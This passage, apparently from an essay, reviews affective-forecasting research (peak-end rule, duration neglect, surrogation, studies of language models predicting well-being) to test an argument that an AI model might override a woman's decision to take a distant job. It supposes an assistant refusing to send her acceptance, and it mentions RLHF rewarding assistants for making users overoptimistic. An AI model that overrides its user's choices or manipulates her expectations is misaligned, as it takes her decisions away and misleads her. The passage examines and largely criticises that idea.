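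Daily errors can be much larger than the 2-point average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Someone who predicts 20 points too high for Monday and 16 too low for Tuesday is 2 points too high on average. A better measure of how useful the daily forecasts were is whether people felt better on the days they expected to. When people predicted 10 points more positive feeling than was usual for them, they felt about 3 points more. They tended to be right about the direction of the change but greatly overestimated its size.

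Weekly forecasts did worse on one test. People who predicted a better week reported better moods during it, but their predictions were not reliably related to how they rated the week afterward. This may be because a programming error left Moeck and colleagues with only 157 of these final ratings.

Each morning for two weeks, 69 people in a second study named the thing they were least looking forward to that day. They expected it to feel slightly worse than it did, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and they were fairly good at telling which days' events would be worse than usual for them. Forecasts like these are probably accurate enough for everyday decisions, such as whether to arrange something pleasant after a difficult meeting.

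Choosing a job is harder than predicting how tomorrow will feel. Moeck's participants predicted their feelings on days much like others they had lived through, and they went on to live every day they had ranked. The woman is comparing two versions of next year, one in an unfamiliar city, and she will live through only one of them. These results make it less likely that she is hopeless at forecasting her feelings, but they don't show that she has ranked her two options correctly.

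### When an error changes a choice

Suppose one job would raise a person's happiness by 1 point and another by 2, but she expects gains of 2 and 4. She still correctly prefers the second job. Multiplying every effect by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a person who exaggerated every effect by the same factor would always rank her options correctly.

She could still give up too much for the better job. Suppose an extra point of happiness is worth $5,000 a year to her. The second job is then worth $5,000 a year more to her than the first, but because she has doubled both effects, she thinks it is worth $10,000 more. If it pays $7,000 less, she will take it and be worse off. She will make the wrong choice whenever the pay cut is between $5,000, the true value of the difference, and $10,000, her exaggerated estimate. She could also give up time instead of money, like the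 professor who gave up her weekends to win tenure.

Neglecting part of an option is more dangerous, because it can reverse her ranking of the options. Suppose option A has an obvious attraction worth +1, such as a better office, and drawbacks she overlooks that add up to −1.5, such as lonely weekends, so its true effect is −0.5. Option B has an obvious attraction worth +0.5 and nothing she overlooks, so it is better than A by one point. If she doubles the obvious attractions and ignores everything else, she expects +2 from A and +1 from B, so she chooses A.

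She chooses wrongly because she overlooks the lonely weekends, not because she doubles the value of the obvious attractions. If she had judged those attractions exactly, she would have expected +1 from A and +0.5 from B, and still chosen A. An assistant that halved her forecasts would therefore leave her with the same wrong choice and more confidence in it. To help her, it would have to notice the lonely weekends. The true ranking is the reverse of hers when the difference she overlooks favours the other option and is larger than the difference she sees. Here she overlooks a difference of 1.5 points in B's favour and sees one of 0.5 in A's.

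Both sides' figures in the dispute over g are limited evidence about how well people choose. People who exaggerate every option by the same proportion can have a large g and still pick the best one. Someone who overrates one option by a point and underrates another by a point has an average error of zero, and so a g of zero, but may pick the worse option.

Forecasting errors go in both directions. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed studies from the previous few years. Most studies of negative feelings found overestimates, but studies of positive feelings were split between overestimates, underestimates and no significant error. Errors that differ between positive and negative feelings give more reason to worry that people will rank options in the wrong order, since one option may offer mostly pleasures and another mostly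 relief from something unpleasant.

### Keeping options open

To show that a forecasting error leads to bad choices, researchers have to measure what people choose as well as what they predict. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) measured both for the choice between a decision that people can change later and one that is final. Being able to change one's mind has an obvious advantage and a disadvantage that is easier to overlook. People tend to find reasons to like what they are stuck with, but may not do so while they can still exchange it.

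Researchers taught photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student made prints of two photographs that meant something to them, then chose one to keep and gave up the other. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, though only one did. For others the choice was final. The students who were asked to predict their feelings expected the option to swap to make no difference. But among the students who lived with their choice, those who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could.

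The analysis of actual feelings included only 25 students, and they knew before choosing whether they could change their minds. Those making a final choice may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and then chose between their third and fourth picks. The experimenter waited until after the choice to tell them whether they could exchange the poster during the next month.

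Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it ranked it about the same. Careful choosing cannot explain the difference, because everyone had already chosen. Again, the students who made predictions expected no effect. The sample was small and the result was only just statistically significant, but it agrees with the photography study.

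The researchers then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. About 66% chose the one that allowed exchanges, in which students had ended up less satisfied with their posters. The dispute over effect sizes hardly bears on this finding, because Levine and colleagues left the paper out of their pooled figures, saying it measured something other than emotion. The students entirely overlooked the effect of allowing exchanges, and that matters however accurately they predicted the strength of their feelings about other things.

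This is fairly good but indirect evidence for the premise that forecasting errors change choices. One group of students said which version they would prefer to join, and a different group was assigned to a version and lived with a poster. The people who most want to keep their options open may also be the people whose satisfaction suffers least from it. The stakes were also low, since the worst outcome of preferring the exchange was liking a free poster slightly less.

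Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change a decision can improve satisfaction when someone knows little about the home, job or marriage partner they must choose, because the chance of a dreadful mistake is then large. They add that people may also enjoy knowing that they can change their minds. So they do not conclude that people should always make final decisions.

Suppose the woman's present employer offers to hold her job for three months while she tries the new one. The poster experiment suggests she might settle in more slowly if she can still go back. An assistant concerned only with how content she will be after three months might advise her to turn the offer down. But the students had seen both posters when they chose, whereas she has never lived in the new city. If she hates it there, being able to return could spare her far more unhappiness than settling in slowly would cause.

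## Should a forecast aim at feelings as lived or as remembered?

Suppose the woman takes the job. She spends ten lonely months in the new city, then makes some friends and wins a promotion just before the year ends. If her assistant asked her every evening how she felt, most of her answers would be gloomy. If it asked her only at the end how the year had gone, she might well say fine. An assistant could therefore forecast her evening answers perfectly and still be wrong about her answer at the end of the year, or the reverse.

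The size of a forecasting error depends on whether the forecast is compared with feelings as lived or as remembered, as Moeck and colleagues found with forecasts of the next day's bad feelings.

### Adding up the moments

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues propose a way to measure an experience as a person lives it. The person rates how good or bad she feels at each moment, with zero meaning neither. The total experienced utility of the episode is the sum of her ratings over its length, so forty minutes of steady pain are twice as bad as twenty. The economist Francis Edgeworth had a similar idea in 1881, when he imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a curve, with the area under it giving the quantity of happiness.

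Kahneman and colleagues prove that a sum of this kind is the right measure if three assumptions hold. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode must leave its total unchanged. Raising the rating of any moment must not lower the total. Replacing part of an episode with a better part must raise the total, whatever comes before or after.

These assumptions do not yet allow anyone to add the raw ratings. A pain she rates at 8 may be more than twice as bad as one she rates at 4, and then the ratings need converting first. For an episode of n minutes, the formula is

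total = v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ)

where u is her rating for each minute and v converts the ratings into amounts that add up, with v(0) = 0. Adding the raw ratings requires a further assumption, roughly that one extra point makes the same difference anywhere on the scale.

The order of the moments therefore doesn't affect the total. A year that starts badly and ends well has the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. It also follows that adding a period of pure discomfort can never make an episode better.

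The assumption about replacing parts is the easiest to doubt. A long afternoon walk may be pleasant, but not for someone who has played tennis all morning. Kahneman and colleagues answer that they are adding up feelings rather than activities. If the tennis has tired her out, she will give the walk lower ratings, and the sum will be lower too. This works only if her ratings capture everything that matters about each moment. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 article on the proposal, argues that it may be hard to find episodes that meet this condition and are also independent of the episodes around them. The woman's first year in a new city probably isn't independent, since she might accept a lonely spring for the sake of a career that benefits her much later.

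### The peak and the end

People looking back on an experience do not seem to add up how they felt at each moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed people short films without a plot, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and others unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. In one of the two experiments, viewers moved a sliding knob as they watched to show how they felt, then rated each film overall.

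The best predictor of a viewer's overall rating was the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end. This average correlated with the overall ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for it, a film's length had almost no relation to its rating. Psychologists call the first pattern the "peak-end rule", which holds that people remember an episode as about as good or bad as the average of its peak and its end. They call the weak effect of length "duration neglect".

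If people remember pain this way, adding some milder pain at the end should make the memory less unpleasant. Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less for most people. The participants then chose which trial to repeat.

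Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 22 chose the long trial, which contained all the pain of the short one plus another half a minute of pain. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Of the 21 people whose pain fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people, 65% chose the long trial.

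Most participants could correctly say how long the trials had lasted, so they had not misjudged the time. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, so they were not trying to prove how tough they were. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who compared a long and a short trial on paper almost always picked the short one. The participants who had been through the trials were choosing between two memories, and they picked the one they disliked less.

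This is stronger evidence of bad choices than most forecasting research provides, because the same people lived through both options and then chose between them. It also weakens the hope that experience will teach people to choose well, since these participants had finished both trials only minutes before. But the pain was brief, and they had nothing to do except endure it. Kahneman and colleagues call their findings illustrative for this reason, and a year in a new city is a very different experience.

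### Colonoscopies

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had 154 patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and rate the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a good deal in length, but length correlated with the later ratings at only 0.03. The average of the worst pain and the pain at the end correlated with them at 0.67.

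The doctors also neglected duration. Their judgements of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted (a correlation of 0.05). An AI system that learned about pain from observers' overall judgements would probably learn to neglect duration too.

In a later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they were having.

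Patients who had the longer version rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and because patients were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute it to the gentler ending.

The trial supports duration neglect better than it supports the peak-end rule. The procedure's length was again only weakly related to remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.10. A patient's average pain over the whole procedure correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. An average also ignores length, since ten minutes and forty minutes at a pain of 4 have the same average. Redelmeier and colleagues did not report a figure for the peak and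 the end combined, so these results don't refute the peak-end rule.

The researchers hoped that a better memory would make patients more willing to come back, because repeat examinations can catch cancer early. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the gentler ending returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for this one and what the doctor found. Even then, the gentler ending could plausibly have raised the odds of returning by as little as 2% or as much as 96%. The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending changes patients' memories, but only weak evidence that it makes them more likely to return.

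### A worked example

Suppose a patient can have either of two versions of a procedure. She would rate her pain from 0 to 10 once a minute, and each extra point would mean the same increase in pain. The numbers are invented.

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each minute | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 2, 5, 8, 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Sum | 22 | 31 |
| Peak | 8 | 8 |
| End | 7 | 1 |
| Peak-end average | 7.5 | 4.5 |

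The long version repeats the short one minute for minute and then adds three more minutes of pain. Its sum is therefore higher by 9, but its peak-end average is lower by 3. The long version would still leave the better memory if patients remembered their average pain instead, which is 4.4 for the long version and 5.5 for the short one, so the reversal doesn't depend on the peak-end rule being exactly right.

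An assistant designed to minimise her pain would book the short version, while one designed to minimise how badly she thinks of the procedure afterwards would book the long one. They would disagree even if both forecast every number in the table perfectly, and more data about her would not change that.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this conflict is for doctors. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, presents it as a moral problem, because a doctor who prolongs the pain causes more of it but leaves the patient thinking the episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, though they may upset some of our assumptions about pain.

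Part of the conflict disappears if the sum covers a longer period, because people also have feelings while they remember. *Back to Bentham?* treats a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as a single extended experience. The long version of the procedure adds 9 points of pain. If the worse memory of the short version gave the patient ten extra minutes of discomfort over the following years, at one point a minute, it would add 10 points. The short version would then have the larger sum, and both assistants would recommend the long one. If she hardly thought about the procedure again, they would still disagree.

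### Holidays

Holidays are closer to what people ask an assistant to arrange. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students on trips averaging about eight days. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip. During it, handheld computers prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt. Four weeks after returning, they recalled how much they had enjoyed it, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same trip again.

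Students who enjoyed their trips more at the time tended to remember them more fondly and to be keener to repeat them. But once the researchers accounted for remembered enjoyment, neither enjoyment at the time nor predicted enjoyment helped predict how much students wanted to go again.

With only 41 students, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of enjoyment during the trip. They also measured whether students wanted to repeat the trip, not whether they booked another. The students' memories and wishes were both overall judgements, given about a week apart, so a general fondness for the trip may have influenced both. Still, the result is consistent with the cold-water experiment, and it comes from a week of ordinary life rather than a minute in a laboratory.

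The study also found signs that expectations shape memories. Students who had predicted a better trip tended to remember a better one, even allowing for how it had felt at the time. An optimistic forecast of how an experience will be remembered may therefore be partly self-fulfilling. If the assistant talks the woman out of her optimism and she moves anyway, she might remember her first year less fondly than if the assistant had said nothing.

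### Satisfaction with life

Life satisfaction, the measure behind the assistant's 6 and 7, is a third possible target. Someone judging her life as a whole considers more than how pleasant it has been. She may also ask whether she has become the person she hoped to be.

Kahneman came to think that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about being happy. As Wirtz and colleagues note, he argued in 1999 that only reports made at the time can measure a person's actual experience, and that later reports are fallible estimates of it. By 2018 he doubted that people try to maximise happiness in that sense. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes him from an interview that year: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives."

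He thought the two goals could conflict. In TIME's *10 Questions for Daniel Kahneman*, he says that spending time with people you like has a large effect on how happy you are, but doesn't necessarily make you satisfied with your life. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*, he observed that people absorbed in long-term goals don't always make time for their friends. The woman could easily enjoy her days more in the new city, among colleagues she likes, and still be less satisfied with her life because she had abandoned a project at home that mattered to her.

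Kahneman was giving his opinion of what people want, and some choices may not aim at any feeling. But his opinion deserves some weight, because he had spent years arguing for measuring momentary feeling and had good reason to defend that approach.

Life satisfaction is also hard to measure. The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues asked people how they interpreted survey questions about well-being. According to UCLA Anderson Review, people disagreed about what a 6 meant and what it meant to move from 4 to 5. They also thought about different periods. Unemployed people tended to answer about their present misery, while older people were more likely to consider their whole lives. Benjamin and his colleagues think a person's interpretation probably changes around major life events.

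Moving to a distant city is such an event. A year after the move, the woman might say 6 because she is thinking about a difficult winter. If she had stayed home, she might say 7 because she would be thinking about her life so far. The assistant could then forecast both numbers correctly even if the move had made her life no worse, because she would be answering a different question in each case.

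### Arguments for each target

The best argument for lived feeling is an example from *Back to Bentham?* A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The shock is plainly bad for him, even though it may never affect how satisfied he says he is with his life. An assistant that aimed only at remembered feelings or life satisfaction would have no reason to steer him to the toaster that doesn't shock him.

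Aiming at memory alone has other odd results. An assistant that aimed only to improve how the woman remembered her year would have much more reason to arrange a wonderful last week than to do anything about the ten lonely months before it. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect also helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction. They remember the intense pleasures and give too little weight to the long stretches of milder misery.

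There is still a case for aiming at remembered feelings, because memories guide later decisions. If a patient avoids a second colonoscopy because she remembers the first as dreadful, that could do her far more harm than a few minutes of discomfort. And by Sunstein and Thaler's test, under which the person herself judges the outcome, a patient who looks back on the gentler ending and is glad of it has done well, even though she had more pain. *My Conversation with Daniel Kahneman* (Cowen, 2018) quotes him giving another reason, that experience is gone in an instant, while memory is "the only thing we get to keep". This reason is weaker, because a pain matters while it lasts even if nothing of it remains.

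Life satisfaction is an appealing target because people can consider their goals when they judge their lives. A parent of a newborn may have a tiring and often unpleasant year and still judge that her life is going better than ever. A forecast of her daily mood would make the year look bad, and she could reasonably say that the assistant had missed what mattered to her. On the other hand, she lives through every hour of the year but may rarely stop to judge it as a whole, which is a reason to forecast her mood instead.

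### Who chooses the target

Each of these arguments depends on a view about what makes a life go well, and psychological data cannot settle which view is right. Kahneman and colleagues accept that their own measure applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard.

The distinction between lived and remembered feelings affects two premises of the argument for overriding the woman. The premise that her choice should serve her later feelings is incomplete unless it specifies which kind. So is the premise that the assistant forecasts better than she does, because it might be better at predicting her daily mood but worse at predicting how she will look back on the year.

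A defender of the argument can reply that the targets often favor the same choice. The students in the holiday study mostly remembered good trips as good, and if staying at home beats moving on all three measures, the assistant doesn't need to rank the measures. That's fair, but it limits the argument to cases where the measures agree. Combining them into one score wouldn't extend the argument to other cases, because somebody would have to decide how much each measure should count.

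The woman herself is the natural person to decide, though her answer may depend on when the assistant asks. People who compare the cold-water trials on paper almost always prefer the short one, while people who have been through both usually prefer the long one. Wirtz and colleagues report that the second group still preferred the long trial after researchers had explained the difference to them. Both groups are judging for themselves, and neither has misunderstood the facts.

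An AI company may choose between lived and remembered feelings without noticing. Measuring feelings as lived would require interrupting users many times a day, while remembered feelings take only one question afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues expected researchers to keep relying on retrospective ratings because they are much easier to collect. An assistant trained on such ratings would forecast how people will remember feeling, though the company might well describe it as predicting what makes people happy.

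Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that almost completely ignore duration deserve respect, but they say they do not mean to support paternalism. They want to undermine one argument against it, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the high risk that people with coercive power will abuse it are better reasons to leave people alone.

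## Can an AI forecast a person's feelings better than the person?

A stranger's report of an experience can be a better guide to how a person will feel about it than the person's own imagination. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings from such reports "surrogation." If a woman is considering a move and her AI assistant has records of people who made similar moves, it could draw on many of their reports at once to predict how she would feel.

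### Asking someone who has been there

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) used speed dates to test surrogation, which means predicting your own feelings from another person's experience. Women students predicted how much they would enjoy five minutes with a man they had not met. Some saw his photograph and a short profile, which according to Time magazine gave details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with him. Their errors were about half as large as those of the women who saw the profile, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.

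The study is tiny, with 25 women according to its abstract. Press accounts mention 33 women and eight men, so the other eight women presumably supplied the first ratings. All the women saw both kinds of information before the date. This kept the two groups equally well informed, but the stranger's rating could have predicted their enjoyment partly by influencing how much they liked the man.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they were. Half read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how one student had felt on being assigned the least flattering type. All of them then received that type. The students who knew only about the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63% less error.

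Three quarters of the women thought the profile would have given them a better forecast than other people's experiences did. A person might therefore reject a good forecast from an AI just because it was based on other people's experiences. Their confidence in their own guess would be weak evidence that the guess was right.

Walsh and Ayton (2009) point out that surrogation improved forecasts when people knew the other person's feelings but lacked the information they would need to imagine the event. The woman will have both kinds of information, and may give her imagination too much weight. An assistant could weigh the two better, but these experiments did not test this.

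Reactions to a move also vary more than reactions to a speed date. Gilbert argues that people agree widely about what is pleasant and painful, and that friends and neighbours agree even more. That seems right about five minutes with a charming or tedious man, but one person may flourish in a city that makes another miserable. In that case, a single mover's report is little help in predicting how someone else would feel there. Averaging a thousand reports would remove the effect of chance events in any one mover's year, but it would predict the typical reaction, which may differ from that of the person deciding whether to move.

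Reports of how an experience felt should come from people who had it recently. For a cruise, Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) recommends asking someone who has just stepped off the ship. Someone who moved ten years ago can only report a memory of the move, which may differ from how it felt at the time.

Even without an AI, the woman might improve her forecast a good deal by calling three people who recently took jobs in the same city.

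### Guessing at someone else's feelings

An outsider who has no reports must imagine how the other person will feel, and outsiders seem to do this badly. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (Barkan, 2024) reviews research by Igou suggesting that people overestimate how badly and for how long misfortune will affect others, because they know less about how others cope. The error was smaller for people they knew well. Barkan also recalls hearing from a drug company that doctors treating kidney cancer insisted on giving patients breaks from treatment, while the patients preferred to finish it in one stretch.

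Barkan's experiment had 120 students plan whether they would accept a second gamble after winning or losing a first one, then decide again once they knew the result. Some decided for themselves, and others decided as they thought an ordinary student or a close friend would. Plans for the ordinary student changed more after the result than participants' plans for themselves. Plans for the friend also changed, but in the opposite direction. Participants guessed both the other person's plan and reaction, so the experiment shows how people imagine others but can't measure how accurately they predict them.

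Barkan suggests that people forecast better for themselves because they live through the outcome and can notice their mistakes. An assistant could notice its own mistakes only if it asked its users how things turned out, but it could then learn from far more outcomes than any friend or doctor.

### Predicting satisfaction from a profile

The largest tests of language models on this subject ask them to guess how satisfied a person is now from a description of that person. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used the answers that 64,000 people in 64 countries gave to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes and living conditions. They turned each person's answers about age, health, income, work and other matters into a short profile, then asked four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and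 Gemma 3 27B) to estimate the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

The models' guesses differed from people's own answers by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression, which weights each item in the profile by how well it predicts satisfaction, was off by 1.37 points. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the actual satisfaction scores of 80% of respondents before testing it on the rest. Even so, its error was larger than the one-point difference the woman's assistant uses to argue for staying.

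All the methods did worst with dissatisfied people, who scored 4 or below. The models also missed much of the difference between countries. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as income and health, people's real answers differed from those in the United States by −2.1 to +1.0 points, depending on the country. In the models' estimates, these differences were mostly within half a point of zero.

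All four models gave too little weight to perceived freedom, meaning how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives. People who feel freer report being considerably more satisfied. Most of the models also gave too much weight to education. An assistant with the same bias would tend to underestimate how much a user might mind being overruled, which would favour intervention. The survey does not show that overruling someone lowers her satisfaction, since being satisfied may make people feel freer.

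Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models partly follow associations in language. To test this, they gave models invented research papers linking absurd habits, such as listening to unicorn voices, to higher or lower life satisfaction. Three of the four models then adjusted their predictions for similarly worded habits the papers had not mentioned. A model given a lot of text about exciting careers in big cities might generalise in the same way, though the experiment used only fictional habits.

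*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with 93,901 people from the same survey and six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within an income group, people's real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The standard deviations of the models' predictions were between 0.86 and 1.64 points, which is 24% to 60% lower.

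Some of this compression is what a sensible forecaster should produce. If two people have identical profiles and one reports a 4 while the other reports an 8, the best single guess for both is 6. Powdthavee found that regressions compress the differences too. But a compressed forecast of 6 for a particular woman may reflect how people like her tend to feel more than how she feels.

Forecasts can understate the differences between people without understating the effects of their circumstances. Each step up a ten-step income scale went with 0.22 more points of satisfaction in the real data and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the models' predictions. Stretching all the forecasts by the same amount therefore wouldn't correct them.

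### How the question changes the rating

A forecast can also depend on how the model is prompted. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the simplest condition, the models rated each sum in a separate prompt.

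The ratings barely depended on the size of the sum. Marks and Vollberg described them with a power function,

rating = β × (amount)^ρ

where β sets the overall strength of the feeling and ρ sets how fast it grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning ten times as much feels ten times as good. A standard estimate for people, drawn from their choices, is about 0.88, which makes it feel 7.6 times as good. In the nine models that developers had trained to follow instructions, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.2, winning ten times as much feels only about 1.6 times as good.

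Eight of these nine models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People doing the same task rate gains and equal losses as about equally intense, but they usually give losses more weight when choosing between gambles.

When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The bias towards gains vanished in one model and reversed slightly in the other. Marks and Vollberg asked the models for first-person ratings, not predictions of a user's feelings, so an assistant forecasting for someone else might behave differently. Still, a developer could get a different comparison of "go" and "stay" by having an assistant score them in separate prompts rather than side by side.

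Models may miss some feelings more easily than others. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which used images and text to test how well models predict emotional responses across cultures, found that they predicted striking emotions such as surprise and amusement too often and quieter ones such as contentment too rarely. People may have a similar weakness. In the week-long study by Moeck and colleagues, participants overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel the next day, but not how relaxed or peaceful. If the new job offers excitement and home offers contentment, the woman and her assistant could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the forecast is right.

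### Forecasting one person over time

An assistant that follows one person for months could learn things no survey profile contains. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers predicted people's next-day mood from phones and wearable sensors with moderate success, though accuracy varied greatly from person to person. In one project it describes, models fitted to individuals predicted the severity of depression better than a single model for everyone.

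Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, tried to predict which social media sessions people would regret. For a week, 21 people carried a phone that logged their app use and wore a cheap smartwatch. Together they rated their regret after 1,445 sessions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a model to identify the sessions each person would regret more than usual, using only data from before the session began, such as the hour and the previous day's screen time.

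Given two sessions from the same person, the model ranked the more regretted one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding smartwatch data hardly helped, since phone data alone gave 73%. The model met the researchers' standard for individual use for only five of 19 people. The researchers split each person's sessions at random between training and testing, so the model could learn from sessions that came after the ones it was predicting. A real assistant would have only past sessions to learn from and would probably do worse.

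The feeling of having spent longer than intended best explained people's regret. Once the researchers accounted for that feeling, the link between regret and actual session length was only half as strong. People rated both their regret and how far they overran afterwards, so those who were annoyed with themselves may have exaggerated the overrun. But the finding suggests a modest use for such forecasts. An assistant could ask people how long they mean to spend and remind them when the time is up, which holds them to their own plan.

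Ahmed and colleagues did not ask participants to predict their own regret. No published study seems to have had both a model and a person forecast that person's mood, satisfaction or regret, and then checked which forecast was closer. Without such a study, which would test it directly, the claim in premise 3 that the assistant forecasts better than the woman does is a guess.

People's forecasts of their own feelings would not be trivial to beat. In *Biased Affective Forecasting*, 85 young adults' forecasts of their positive and negative feelings correlated at 0.45 and 0.43 with what they later reported. Part of that accuracy probably comes from cheerful people knowing that they are usually cheerful, which a model can also learn. In the data from Moeck and colleagues, more than half of the variation in feelings was between people, so a model could look accurate across a large group by learning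 each person's usual level and nothing about their particular days.

A simple correction, without any AI, might make people's forecasts of tomorrow's mood more accurate. Moeck's participants felt about 3 points better than usual when they predicted 10 points better. So if a woman's usual level is 50 out of 100 and she predicts 70 for tomorrow, a better guess is about 56. On average, the corrected forecasts should be closer than hers, but they would stay in the same order, so the option she expects to feel best would still rank first. A study that compared only the size of the errors could therefore find an AI assistant more accurate than people without showing that it would improve any of their choices.

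Personal data helps an AI most when it forecasts how a person will feel about an option she already knows. If she is deciding whether to move to a new city, her assistant may have records of several hundred ordinary days at home but none in the new city.

### The option she doesn't take

Predicting satisfaction from a profile means estimating how satisfied people with that profile are. A model could do this very well and still be no use to the woman, who needs to know how satisfied she would be if she went, compared with if she stayed.

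One reason is that people who move have usually chosen to. If most people who accept distant jobs expected to like the change, their reports will make moving look better than it would be for someone reluctant. If most were unhappy at home, their reports could make moving look worse than it is. Matching the woman to movers of her age and income doesn't remove this problem, because their records may not show why they moved.

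The bigger difficulty is that she will live through only one of the options. Suppose the assistant forecasts 6 if she moves to the new city and 7 if she stays home. If both forecasts are 1.5 points too high, staying is still better by one point, so the advice to stay is right. If the forecast for moving is one point too low and the forecast for staying is one point too high, she would actually be at 7 in the new city and 6 at home, so the advice is wrong. The errors are smaller in the second case, but they lead to worse advice. A researcher could tell the two cases apart only by observing the same woman in both lives.

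Experiments can partly solve this problem. If researchers randomly assigned similar people to move or stay, the difference in average satisfaction between the groups would estimate the average effect of moving. But an average gain of one point could mean that everyone gains one, or that half gain four and half lose two, in which case the woman would still not know which half she was in.

Powdthavee gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 people and had it predict each person's life satisfaction at all ten income steps, changing nothing else in the profile. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step. Nobody knows whether these forecasts are right, because each person reported their satisfaction at only one income.

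Feeling regret is likewise different from having lost something. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that few studies measure it from the user's side. Researchers can ask the woman whether she feels regret, but to measure her loss they would need to know the value of the option she gave up. She might not regret staying at home even if the move would have made her much happier, because she will never find out.

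An assistant that acts on its forecast also changes what it was forecasting. If it refuses to send her acceptance, she will be staying because her software kept her there, and she may resent that every time work goes badly. Its forecast of 7 for staying doesn't account for this resentment, because it comes from people who chose to stay. Talking to the assistant may affect her feelings too. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) used the emotional tone of what people wrote to model how their happiness changed during chatbot conversations. An assistant that spoke to her every day could make its forecasts come true by cheering her up if she stayed or dwelling on her loneliness if she moved.

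Its mistakes would also be hard to detect. Suppose it keeps her at home, and a year later she reports a 7. The company records an accurate forecast and a successful intervention, even if she would have been at 8 in the new city. The more often the assistant overrides people, the fewer chances it has to discover that it was wrong.

### Training on hindsight

Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A user who rates advice as soon as she gets it is partly rating how well she expects things to turn out, and the assistant can influence that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards assistants for making users too optimistic. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators rate the advice only after seeing a simulated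 outcome.

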